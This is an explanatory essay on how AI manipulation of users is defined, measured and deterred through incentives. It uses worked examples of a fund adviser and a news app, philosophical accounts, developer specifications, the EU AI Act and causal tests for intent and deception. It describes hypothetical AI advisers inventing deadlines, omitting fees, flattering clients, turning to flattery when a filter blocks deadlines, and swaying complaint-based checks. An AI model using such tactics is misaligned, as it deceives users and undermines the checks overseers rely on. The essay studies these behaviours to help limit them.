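# Manipulation of human principals by AI systems: how it is defined, measured and limited by incentives

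## Principals, agents and mechanisms

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or degrading a person's reasoning. An AI system can manipulate the person it serves, changing what that person believes, wants or chooses in ways they would reject if they understood them. AI systems have more opportunities to do this now that they manage inboxes and place trades as well as answer questions, as Bergemann, Koh and Morris observe in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026). Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about where ordinary persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Economists, meanwhile, have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and may have different aims. Their remedy is mechanism design, the study of rules under which the agent does best by telling the truth and doing as asked.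 It is still unclear how much of this remedy applies to an AI system that can manipulate its principal.

### A client, an adviser and two funds

A client is choosing whether to invest in a risky fund or a safe one. An AI adviser knows which is better, but the client does not. Before hearing any advice, she believes the risky fund has a 0.3 probability of being better. The adviser gains if she buys the risky fund, whether or not it is better.

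A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party. The client's payoff is 1 if she buys the better fund and 0 if she buys the worse one. The adviser's is 1 if she buys the risky fund and 0 if she buys the safe one. With no adviser, she buys the safe fund and expects 0.7. With perfect information she would get 1 every time, so good advice is worth up to 0.3 to her. But if the adviser always says "risky" and she believes it, she expects 0.3, well below the 0.7 she expects with no adviser.

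Bergemann and colleagues offer two readings of what an AI adviser "gains", neither of which requires it to want money. On the literal reading, the payoff is the reward the system received in training, though they add that the preferences that emerge from training are often opaque. On the looser reading, "preference" is shorthand for coherent behaviour. If the adviser's choices are stable enough, an observer can describe them as if the adviser were maximising something. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system may fail to act on an incentive because of limited data, too little training or low capacity.

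### Whose adviser is it?

So far the client has been the only principal, but a deployed AI system usually has several. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It names three principals: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users who talk to those products. In the fund case these would be the AI company that trained the model (the developer), the bank that put it on its website (the operator) and the client (the user). If the bank earns a fee on the risky fund, the adviser may favour that fund simply because the bank instructed it to.

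Economists call the gap between what a principal intended and what the agent delivered *agency loss*. A client who believes an adviser that always says "risky" has a loss of 0.7, the difference between 1 and 0.3. The bank wanted to sell the risky fund, so its loss is zero. Only the client has a complaint, because the adviser is manipulating its user while serving its operator faithfully.

Developers have written different rules for this conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its counterpart to Anthropic's document, ranks instructions in a chain of command: OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of "developers" (its word for what Anthropic calls operators), then the user's. It notes that users may be unaware of the developer's messages and that the two parties' goals may not align. The model must never steer a user in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". Honesty towards the user, however,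 is a default that a developer can override with an explicit instruction. In one example, a company tells its bot to conceal that it runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply to a user who asks is that the bot isn't sure. However, OpenAI says it will not allow the use of its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and its usage policies forbid some forms of deception. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further update to the *Model Spec* on 18 August 2026, but the summary of changes does not mention these rules.

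Askell and Carlsmith set a different limit. Operators may restrict what Claude helps with, and in a genuine conflict between operator and user Claude should lean towards the operator, but an operator may not turn Claude against the user's basic interests. By default, and whatever the operator says, Claude should not deceive users in ways that could cause real harm, or manipulate them psychologically against their own interests, for example through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions. In the fund case, the bank could tell the adviser to discuss only the bank's own two funds, but could not tell it to invent a deadline of midnight tonight. Both companies concede that their models do not always behave as these documents intend, so the documents describe each company's limits without establishing how often its models exceed them.

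When the developer also runs the product, the conflict is within one firm. OpenAI began putting advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Users could avoid them by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). Google and Microsoft also sell advertising around AI-generated answers, as *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) documents. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, a commitment about training that users cannot check directly.

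*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) offers some evidence of what happens when the commercial interest does affect the answer. It measured how often twelve language models recommended a sponsored option. The average was 47% for ten open-source models and 53% for two OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4o. When a short request for a comparison was added to the user's message, the averages fell to 1% and 0%, respectively. Both OpenAI models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. But the size of the drop suggests that the models were able to compare the options, and that users who didn't ask for a comparison were given the sponsored recommendation about half the time.

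### Beliefs, preferences and choices

Carroll and colleagues describe incentives to alter a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. An adviser that wants the risky fund sold could target any of the three, and this case shows why it is useful to distinguish them.

The adviser can change the client's beliefs by telling her something, true or false, that raises her estimate from 0.3. With the payoffs above, she buys the risky fund once her estimate passes one half.

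The AI can also change her preferences without changing her estimate. Suppose a long conversation about boldness convinces her that picking a risky winner is worth three times as much as picking a safe one. Her expected payoff is now 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 from the risky fund and 0.7 from the safe one. She buys the risky fund even though she still believes, correctly given what she knows, that it is probably the worse buy.

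Finally, the adviser can influence her choice directly by filling in the order form with the risky fund and leaving her to change it. Her estimate is still 0.3 and her payoffs are unchanged, but changing the form takes effort, so she signs. Carroll and colleagues cite a real example, organ-donor forms, where changing the default has a large effect on how many people register.

The bank's sales record is the same in all three cases, so an observer cannot tell from purchases alone which route the adviser took. An observer can check the client's beliefs about the funds against the funds themselves, but has no such check for a change in her preferences, because the harm depends on which preferences are used to judge it. She lost 0.4 in expectation by her old payoffs and gained 0.2 by her new ones. Always using the old payoffs would count any change of taste as damage. Carroll and colleagues object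 to that baseline because people change without anyone manipulating them, and often for the better.

### Priors, updating and equilibrium

The client's 0.3 is her *prior*, the probability she assigns before the evidence comes in. *Bayesian updating* is the rule for revising it, and the revision depends on how the adviser behaves as well as on what it says. Suppose she knows that it always says "risky" when the risky fund is better, and also says "risky" one time in five when the safe fund is better. Picture 100 clients in her position. For 30 of them the risky fund is better, and all 30 hear "risky". For the other 70 the safe fund is better, and 14 of those hear "risky" too. So 44 clients hear the word and it is true for 30 of them. Her revised probability is

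0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.3 / 0.44 ≈ 0.68,

which is above one half, and she buys. If the adviser said "risky" to all 100, the same calculation would return 0.3, because a word the adviser uses every time carries no information.

Fourteen of the 100 clients end up in the wrong fund even though all of them reasoned perfectly. Without advice, 30 would have chosen wrongly. A biased adviser can therefore be worth listening to, and how far it can exploit a rational listener can be calculated separately.

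But once the adviser sees that the safe fund is better, it has no reason to stick to the one-in-five rule. Saying "risky" every time would sell more, as long as clients went on believing it. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no party gains by deviating alone. Honest advice and a trusting client are not in equilibrium, since the adviser gains by exaggerating. One equilibrium is an adviser that always says "risky" and a client who ignores it, because she has no reason to listen and the adviser can't gain by changing what it says. She buys the safe fund and expects 0.7, and the adviser gets nothing. If the adviser had been honest and she had trusted it, she would have expected 1 and the adviser would have sold the risky fund 30% of the time.

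Both would do better if the adviser could bind itself to honesty before it learned which fund was better. Binding oneself to a rule before knowing the facts is called *commitment*, and the one-in-five adviser needs it as much as the honest one. An operator might provide it by fixing and publishing the adviser's rule, if clients could verify that the adviser followed it.

### Rules that make honesty pay

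The principal can also commit to a *mechanism*, a rule fixed in advance that bases the agent's rewards or permissions on what the agent reports and does. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the example of a gold mine owner who cannot see whether the miner works hard. Hard work costs the miner the equivalent of $10 and raises the chance of a $2,000 find, rather than a $500 one, from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the miner shirks. With a $100 bonus for the large find, hard work raises his expected bonus from about $33 to $67, which more than covers the effort, and the owner's expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433. The owner doesn't need to see the effort because the bonus depends on the gold found, which the miner in this example cannot fake.

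The miner's effort is a hidden action, a problem economists call moral hazard. The other standard problem is hidden information, or adverse selection. The fund adviser's client faces both. She can't see what the adviser knows or whether it has a stake in the sale (hidden information), or which facts it chose to leave out (hidden action).

Now give the adviser a mechanism. A year after the sale somebody checks which fund was the better buy, and the adviser loses 2 if the client bought the risky fund and the safe one was better. Selling her the worse fund now brings the adviser 1 − 2 = −1, while telling her to buy the safe one brings 0. When the risky fund really is better, selling it still brings 1. Honesty is the best policy in both situations, the client can work this out for herself, and she gets the better fund every time. (For a software adviser, a "loss" would mean a lower reward in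 training, or the removal of a permission.)

A mechanism with this property is *incentive-compatible*. When the agent also acts, Bergemann and colleagues set a stricter requirement. Reporting truthfully and then following the recommendation must serve the agent at least as well as lying, disobeying or doing both. Suppose the adviser places the order itself, and the penalty falls only on false reports that the risky fund is better. It can then report "safe", buy the risky fund anyway, and collect its gain with no penalty. To prevent this, the penalty must depend on the purchase as well as the report.

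### What a bound needs

A bound on manipulation is a guarantee that some quantity stays below a given number whatever the adviser does. In the fund case, the quantity might be the share of clients who buy the worse fund, and the penalty of 2 keeps it at zero. This guarantee depends on the check after a year, and in particular on the adviser not having influenced that check.

If customer complaints replace the check, the adviser loses 2 only when a client who bought the worse fund complains, which happens with probability *q*. Selling the worse fund then brings 1 − 2*q* on average, which is profitable whenever *q* is below one half. An adviser that is good at reassuring people can lower *q*. If the penalty rises to 10, the sale is still profitable as long as the adviser can get *q* below 0.1.

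Random error in the check is much less of a problem. If the check names the wrong fund at random one time in five, selling the worse fund brings 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6 on average and selling the better one brings 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, so the adviser still does better by being honest. A noisy measure can therefore support a bound, but a measure that the adviser can influence may not, however precise it looks.

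Contract theory has a version of this point. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, write that real contracts have gaps partly because some variables "cannot be verified by enforcers at reasonable cost". They also warn that strong rewards for a measurable task can degrade performance on an unmeasurable one. For example, a bank that penalised only bad purchases might get an adviser that chose the right fund but neglected to explain the risks.

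Asking the client whether the adviser manipulated her has the same problem. She won't have noticed covert influence, and Carroll and colleagues add that the question can prompt people to answer yes. The adviser has also had the opportunity to shape her answer.

Definition, measurement and mechanism design therefore depend on one another. A definition has to specify what to measure, such as a false belief, a shifted preference or a choice the client would disown. Someone then has to observe it through a channel the adviser has not influenced, and only then can a rule attach consequences to it. Observation is easy in the fund case because the funds' results come from outside the conversation. When an adviser has talked someone into a career or out of a friendship, there is no comparable figure to check a year later.

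## How manipulation differs from persuasion

When no outside measure, such as a fund's return, can show whether advice did harm, we have to judge the advice by how it worked. Philosophers usually start from two clearer kinds of influence. Rational persuasion offers a person reasons that she can examine and reject. Coercion narrows her options until only one is acceptable, as when a robber demands her wallet. Manipulation lies somewhere between them, but so do many kinds of influence that nobody minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, mentions graphic warnings about smoking, which can work on fear without adding information, and dressing up for an interview, which reveals little about how the candidate usually is. A useful definition has to exclude these but include guilt trips and gaslighting.

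### Three accounts

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that someone intentionally and covertly influences another person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. The weaknesses may be common biases, such as a buyer's tendency to be swayed by the first number she hears, or a fear particular to her. Manipulation can involve lying but doesn't have to. They object to hidden influence because people normally take account of the influences on them when they decide, and can't do so when an influence is hidden.

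In 1996 Robert Noggle defined manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain norms. Beliefs ought to be true, attention ought to go to what matters most for the choice, and emotions ought to fit the situation. An adviser who dwells on one old market crash may draw too much attention to it without saying anything false. Nagging and emotional blackmail fit this definition badly, since the target may see her situation accurately. Noggle therefore widened his account in 2025, proposing that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that under pressure the mistake is to act against one's own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether pressure works this way.

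In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk focuses instead on how the influencer chose the method. On his definition, someone acts manipulatively if he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. Such a person would have used the method even if it had revealed none. Klenk first called this careless influence, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan meticulously. He doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition. Parents steering a small child often meet both conditions, and he suspects they are often justified.

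### Four hard cases

Suppose the fund adviser tries four tactics on its client. It tells her openly that she should feel guilty for denying her children a higher return. It fills in the order form with the safe fund, which is probably the better one for her. It makes three true points in favour of the risky fund but leaves out the fee. Just before asking for a decision, it accurately compliments her on how well she reads an annual report. The three accounts differ on whether each tactic is manipulative.

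| Tactic | Hidden influence | Faulty mental states | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open guilt trip | No, if she sees how it works | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes, if the adviser would use guilt whether or not it pointed to a reason |
| Helpful default | Depends on whether the form explains it | Probably not | Yes, if the adviser relies on people leaving defaults alone |
| True but selective argument | Yes, if she can't easily tell that something is missing | Yes, if it leaves a false impression | Depends on why the adviser picked those points |
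| Accurate flattery | Yes, if she misses its purpose | Only if it distorts her view of the funds | Yes, if its only purpose is the sale |

The open guilt trip is the standard objection to the hidden-influence account. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels. The father hides nothing. Susser and colleagues anticipated such cases and suspect that the manipulator is usually trying to hide a strategy and failing. On their account, a target who notices the influence can allow for it. Klenk counters with a woman approaching thirty who sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. The case is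 invented, so it can't show how often this happens, but it distinguishes noticing an influence from being able to resist it.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, an adviser who uses the same sales script on two clients manipulates only the one who doesn't see through it. Educating users would then look like a complete remedy. This is a good objection to a definition of *successful* manipulation, but it has less force against Susser and colleagues' treatment of attempts, because they accept that a manipulator whose target sees through him was still attempting to manipulate. The attempt is often what matters when testing an AI system.

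Noggle's account has its own difficulty with Janice, since her father thinks she *ought* to feel extremely guilty. Noggle's 1996 version judges a mental state by the influencer's standards, so the father isn't manipulating her. Other philosophers use an objective standard, by which he is manipulating her if the guilt is out of proportion. The influencer's standards are hard to apply to an AI adviser, because it is unclear whether a language model regards any amount of guilt as fitting. The objective standard avoids that problem but requires somebody to decide how guilty a client should feel.

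Susser and colleagues ask whether a default is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects one. They accept nutrition labels but call putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria "plausibly manipulative", although the benefits may justify it. By the same reasoning, a form that preselects the safe fund is easier to defend if it gives the reason. On Klenk's definition, a well-meaning designer may still be manipulating people if he chose the default because it works, not because it would show the client why the safe fund suits her. Defenders of such designs reply that some influence is unavoidable, since one of the funds has to come first on the form. The encyclopedia answers that some bumping is also unavoidable on a crowded subway, but that doesn't entitle a passenger to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

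As an example of a selective argument, Carroll and colleagues describe keeping someone off a plane by telling her about recent crashes, all of them real. Klenk's definition gives an odd result for this tactic. The test is whether the method reveals reasons *for* the purchase, and three true points in favour of the risky fund reveal some. An adviser that chose those points because they sell is manipulating the client, but an enthusiast who offers them sincerely and never thinks of the fee is not, even though the client pays the fee in both cases. Noggle's account is more useful here because it focuses on the lopsided picture the listener is left with.

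The faulty-states account is weakest on flattery. The client's belief that she reads reports well is true, and her pleasure at hearing so is appropriate, so something goes wrong only if her confidence affects her judgement of the funds. Klenk's definition easily covers the flattery, but it also covers a lot of ordinary politeness. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen accepts that result. He counts calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation go better as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. A safety test based on such a broad definition would flag a chatbot for a friendly opening line.

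Cohen also doubts that manipulation has a strict definition. He sees a cluster of features, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses and a lack of transparency, which cases share to different degrees. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein shares this doubt, but argues that an approximate definition is enough for the law, provided it identifies the kinds of manipulation worth regulating.

### Definitions written for AI systems

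Work on AI has mostly been practical in the same way. In 2021, Kenton and colleagues proposed a definition of manipulation for language agents. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, the definition requires the person's response to benefit the system and names three kinds of harm: bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state, and repercussions for the person. These roughly match three traditional ideas of manipulation, as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure. The definition doesn't mention intent, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that it was broad enough to include a harmless story that plays on the emotions.

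Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ: whether the system has an *incentive* to influence people, whether it acts with *intent*, how *covert* the influence is, and whether it does *harm*. They don't settle on a single definition, and treating any of the four as a strict requirement causes problems.

An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for manipulation. A system may never act on the incentive, and Carroll and colleagues point out that a randomly initialised system could, with a tiny probability, behave as manipulatively as possible by chance. More realistically, a language model might pick up manipulative phrases from novels and websites even if its objective doesn't reward influencing the reader. Incentives are still worth looking for because Carroll and colleagues expect them to cause a significant share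 of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, and causal diagrams offer a formal way to find them.

Covertness is the only axis they think is probably required for manipulation. They argue that a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she agrees to it and coerced if she doesn't. Janice is a counterexample, because she knew what her father was doing and didn't welcome it, but was still free to take the trip. Covertness isn't sufficient either, because people fail to notice many harmless influences. It is also unclear what a user would have to know for the influence to stop being covert. She might know that an AI system is present without knowing how it was trained or how it chooses its replies. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, therefore treat covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation, with guilt trips as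 the standard exception.

Manipulation is also distinct from harm. An adviser that honestly misjudges a fund harms the client without manipulating her. Manipulation can even leave its target better off. The encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into staying away, though it would have been preferable to help her honestly.

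Harm is also hard to measure, because the person's life has to be compared with how it would otherwise have gone. For a recommender system, some researchers try to estimate how a user's preferences would have shifted without it. But "without it" could mean a random selection of posts, a competitor's recommendations or no platform at all, and the user might have become more polarised anyway. Other researchers avoid this comparison by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition includes a program that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises.

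Intent is more contentious than the other three. A definition that leaves it out counts accidental influence as manipulation, but including it requires explaining what intent means for a machine.

### Process harm and outcome harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines manipulation by how the influence works. It builds on a 2024 taxonomy by El-Sayed and colleagues and uses "persuasion" broadly for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately circumvents or degrades the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is the special case in which the influencer deliberately causes a false belief.

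They then separate two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the wrong done to a person by undermining her reasoning, whether or not the attempt succeeds. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt changes what she believes or does in a way that is bad for her.

Counts of process harms and outcome harms can differ widely. Suppose the adviser invents a midnight deadline for 100 clients who would all otherwise have bought the safe fund, and 40 of them switch to the risky one. The risky fund is better with probability 0.3, so about 12 of the 40 gain by switching and 28 lose. That makes 100 process harms but only 28 outcome harms. An average is even more misleading, because the gains offset some of the losses and the mean payoff falls by only 0.16 per client.

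Akbulut and colleagues give two reasons why tests before release need to include process. Testers can reliably observe in advance how a model behaves, whereas its effects on the public come later. And if certain techniques turn out to predict bad outcomes, counting them would give an early warning. Their own experiments give little support to the second reason, because how often the model used manipulative techniques (its *propensity*) did not consistently predict how far people's beliefs or behaviour changed (its *efficacy*).

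Researchers measuring outcomes before an AI system's release can't ethically do serious damage to volunteers, so Akbulut and colleagues measured smaller changes in belief and behaviour. They argue that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

Their claim that manipulation always involves process harm depends on the idea that it violates a person's autonomy. Susser and colleagues likewise see the threat to autonomy as the deeper harm. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy is a question for experiments. If that is right, the 72 clients who were not left worse off may have lost very little. They still have a complaint about how the adviser treated them, because the adviser lied, but it may not be a complaint about lost autonomy.

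### What the law requires

European law puts more weight on outcomes. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". They say the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published under the Act in 2025, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

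The European Parliament's draft of June 2023, which Franklin and colleagues quote, shows how much an outcome-based rule can require. It banned a system only if the system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. This had to lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have taken, in a way that caused or was likely to cause significant harm. The ban would not cover a client who ignores the invented deadline, because the deadline did not change her decision. It also might not cover a client who switches to a slightly worse fund, since a small loss may not count as significant harm.

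Before release, a developer can count how often its model invents deadlines, but the count doesn't settle whether the practice is illegal. It has some bearing on whether the practice is "likely to cause" significant harm, since frequent false urgency in a product that handles people's savings is surely a reason to expect harm. But to estimate the probability of significant harm from the count, the developer would need a reliable link between how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) and how well they work (efficacy), which Akbulut and colleagues did not find.

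Some harms may be too gradual for this approach. Franklin and colleagues objected that the 2023 draft protected people's behaviour but not their preferences. If a long conversation persuades the client that boldness is worth paying for, no decision is distorted at the time, and the bad purchase may come much later. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that conversations with chatbots used for emotional support could worsen a user's mental health over weeks or years, even if each one seems insignificant. He accepts that the Act covers cumulative harm but thinks it is unlikely to prevent this kind. He doubts that telling users they are talking to an AI system will help, because there is some evidence that such labels increase trust. His examples of chatbots encouraging people to harm themselves or others are individual reported cases, which can't show how common the problem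 is.

### Can an AI system manipulate without intent?

Susser and colleagues require the influencer to act intentionally, and so does Noggle, according to Werner (2024) in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. If intention takes a mind with purposes of its own, and a language model has no such mind, then an AI adviser can't manipulate anyone, and only the bank or the developer can, by using the adviser as a tool. This requirement would then exclude the case that worries Carroll and colleagues most, in which the system learns to manipulate people although nobody at the bank or the developer wanted it to.

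Carroll and colleagues respond by inferring intent from behaviour. In their sense, a system intends to do something if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the action affects some objective. They say that this is not a claim about machine minds, and that designers remain responsible for what they build. The definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. A bank's AI adviser that invents a deadline at random, once in 10,000 conversations, has probably malfunctioned. If it instead invents deadlines mainly for clients who hesitate, stops when the bank no longer earns a fee, and turns to flattery when a filter blocks the deadlines, it is behaving as if it were trying to make the sale. An observer can establish this without settling whether it has a mind. Carroll and colleagues admit that researchers don't agree on how to measure intent or how much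 of it is enough, though there are formal tests for parts of the idea.

Imitation is harder to classify. Suppose a model has learned from so much sales copy that it warns every client of an invented deadline, even those who have already decided to buy. The behaviour is systematic but doesn't adapt to anything, so there is little sign of planning. Under a definition that requires planning, this model isn't manipulating, although its clients hear the same lie that a planning model might tell. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* uses a wider boundary, *non-accidental* influence, which seems to include a stable habit of inventing deadlines. In the philosopher Marcia Baron's account, a manipulator must have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it, but need not intend to manipulate. That account fits the imitator, which may have no aim at all, less well than it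 fits an adviser trained only to sell.

A developer deciding whether to retrain the imitating model does not need to settle whether it intended to manipulate, because the false deadlines need fixing either way. In court, however, intent may decide the case. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom, so a trading system that misled a market unintentionally could break UK rules without breaking US ones.

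## Testing for manipulation with causal models

A formal test for manipulation needs a model of how a system's choices affect its reward. Suppose a news app picks one post a day for a user and earns a reward based on the time she spends reading. Showing her an informative post on each of two days earns 1.0 per day. A post that stokes outrage earns only 0.8 on the first day but leaves her angry, and an angry user earns the app 1.5 on the second day, compared with 1.0 for a calm one. Outrage therefore earns 2.3 in total, compared with 2.0 for information. A system trained to maximise the total does best by making her angry, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

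### Drawing the incentive

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of such a situation with nodes and arrows. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses three kinds of node. Decision nodes are choices the system makes, utility nodes are things its training rewards, and structure nodes are everything else that matters, such as the user's mood. An arrow means that one node directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision node shows what the system can observe when it chooses. In the news app, one arrow runs from the first post to the first day's reading time, and a longer path runs from the first post through the user's mood to the second day's reading time.

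The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if its influence over that variable, separated from everything else its choice does, makes a difference to its expected payoff. Write U for the total payoff and M for the user's mood, and let M_d be the mood that post d would produce. There is an incentive on mood if, under every optimal policy,

E[U when M is replaced by M_d] ≠ E[U].

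The best policy here is to stoke outrage, which yields a total of 2.3. If the post stays the same but her mood responds as if it had been an informative one, the first day still yields 0.8, but the second yields only 1.0, and the total falls to 1.8. Because the two totals differ, the system has an incentive to influence her mood.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. A designer can check for such a path before knowing any payoffs, but the check can't show how strong the incentive is or distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. The fund adviser's message affects the adviser's payoff through the client's beliefs whether it contains sound evidence or an invented deadline.

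Even a perfect optimiser may not act on an incentive. Suppose an angry user brings in 1.1 on the second day instead of 1.5. Outrage now earns 1.9 in total, and the app does better to inform her. But if it could inform her and still have her angry the next day, it would earn 2.1, so by the definition the incentive on her mood remains. The app doesn't act on it because the gain from her anger is smaller than the 0.2 that outrage loses on the first day.

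Trained systems are also not perfect optimisers. Carroll and colleagues point out that training can settle on a policy that is better only than similar policies. If an app has tried outrage only on users who left before the second day, the payoff it recorded was 0.8, and training gives it no incentive to try outrage again.

### From incentive to intent

One way to test whether a system is acting on an incentive is to ask what it would do if it already had what the incentive is for. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, base their account of intent on this question. They first define what it means to intend an action. For example, an app intended to post outrage if it posted it, could have posted something else, and expected outrage to serve its goals at least as well as any alternative.

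To test whether the app intended an effect, suppose the effect would happen whatever the app posted. If the user were going to be angry on the second day anyway, informing her would give 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5, more than the 2.3 from stoking outrage. By this test, the app posted outrage in order to affect her mood. Suppose that angry users also insult strangers in the comments, which has no effect on reading time. If the insults were guaranteed, informing her would still give only 2.0, less than 2.3, so the insults are a side effect. Some actions have several purposes, none of which would be enough alone, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look for the smallest set of effects that, if guaranteed, would make an alternative at least as good.

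To intend a particular outcome, the system must also consider it possible and expect no other possible value of that variable to yield higher utility. If a few users get so angry that they delete the app, the app intended to affect their moods but not to lose them as users.

Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome can depend on how someone draws the causal model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student for whom studying lowers utility by 1, good grades raise it by 10, and the job they lead to raises it by another 10. She would still study for the grades if the job were guaranteed, but she would stop if the grades were guaranteed, because the job follows from them. So on their definition she intends the grades but not the job, which is plainly wrong. Adding a separate variable for her sense of accomplishment fixes this. They accept that intention is "very much model dependent",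 but this is awkward for anyone auditing an AI system, because two auditors could agree on everything the system did and still disagree about what it intended.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the same basic test but fix another fault in the 2018 definition, which implies that an agent may intend an outcome it doesn't believe it can influence. They tie intent to the circumstances in which the action makes the difference. If a user was going to read something infuriating elsewhere that evening anyway, the app did not intentionally make her angry with a post, though it may have intentionally made her neighbour angry with the same one. They also prove that the path test for an instrumental control incentive applies to intent. If no path runs from the app's choice through the user's mood to the app's payoff, the app can't intend to affect her mood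 in this sense.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law instead. A system directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- It could have acted otherwise.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, the action can foreseeably cause the result.
- It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it could foresee was less likely to cause it.

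The last clause exists because courts can't observe a defendant's purpose and have to infer it from conduct. But it is very broad. The app can observe and foresee the insults in its comments, and could have made them less likely by informing. Read literally, the clause makes the insults directly intended, even though the app gains nothing from them.

Ashton's separate category of oblique intent fits the insults better. A system *obliquely* intends a side effect if it is almost certain that the side effect will follow from the action or from the intended result. The standard legal example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers but knows that they will die if the bomb goes off. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to this case. Under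 that definition, the man does not intend to kill, because he would have planted the bomb even if the passengers were sure to survive. A test limited to direct intent would likewise clear a system that knowingly harms its users but has no use for the harm.

All these tests require some knowledge of the agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test requires its payoffs and the probabilities it assigns to the effects of each action. Ashton's requires the agent's own estimates of cause and effect. Ashton suggests that algorithms may be easier to inspect than human defendants, but concedes that some reinforcement learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that language models' representations of the world are implicit and hard to read.

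Ward and colleagues offer a version that relies only on behaviour, in which a tester changes the environment and watches whether the system adapts. For the news app, the tester could substitute users whose moods don't respond to posts. Outrage would then earn 1.8, and a system that had been posting it for its effect on the second day should switch to informing. The behavioural test agrees with the subjective one if the system is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it also acts optimally in every altered environment and adapts only when it gains by doing so. Few trained models are likely to meet that standard. A system that keeps posting outrage may be repeating behaviour learned in training, or it may be planning but not have detected the change. Failing to switch is therefore only weak evidence against intent, although switching is good evidence for it.

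### Deception in games

Deception involves a second party with their own beliefs and choices. A *structural causal game* extends the diagrams to several decision-makers. For these games, *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses definitions of belief, intention and deception that refer only to the agents' behaviour.

The example is a standoff between two players. The first player is strong or, with low probability, weak, and chooses to defend or retreat. The second sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The first player does best by always defending, to look strong, and the second does best by attacking only if the first retreats.

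If deception is deliberately causing a false belief, a weak player who defends is deceiving the attacker if the attacker holds a false belief, the player's conduct caused it, and the player intended to cause it. A player who was honestly mistaken about its own strength would not meet the third condition. The first two are met because the attacker believes the weak player is strong, and believes this because that player defended. The test for intent compares defending every time with an honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. If the attacker were never going to attack, the player would choose the honest policy. It therefore defends when weak to prevent an attack, by making the attacker believe it is strong.

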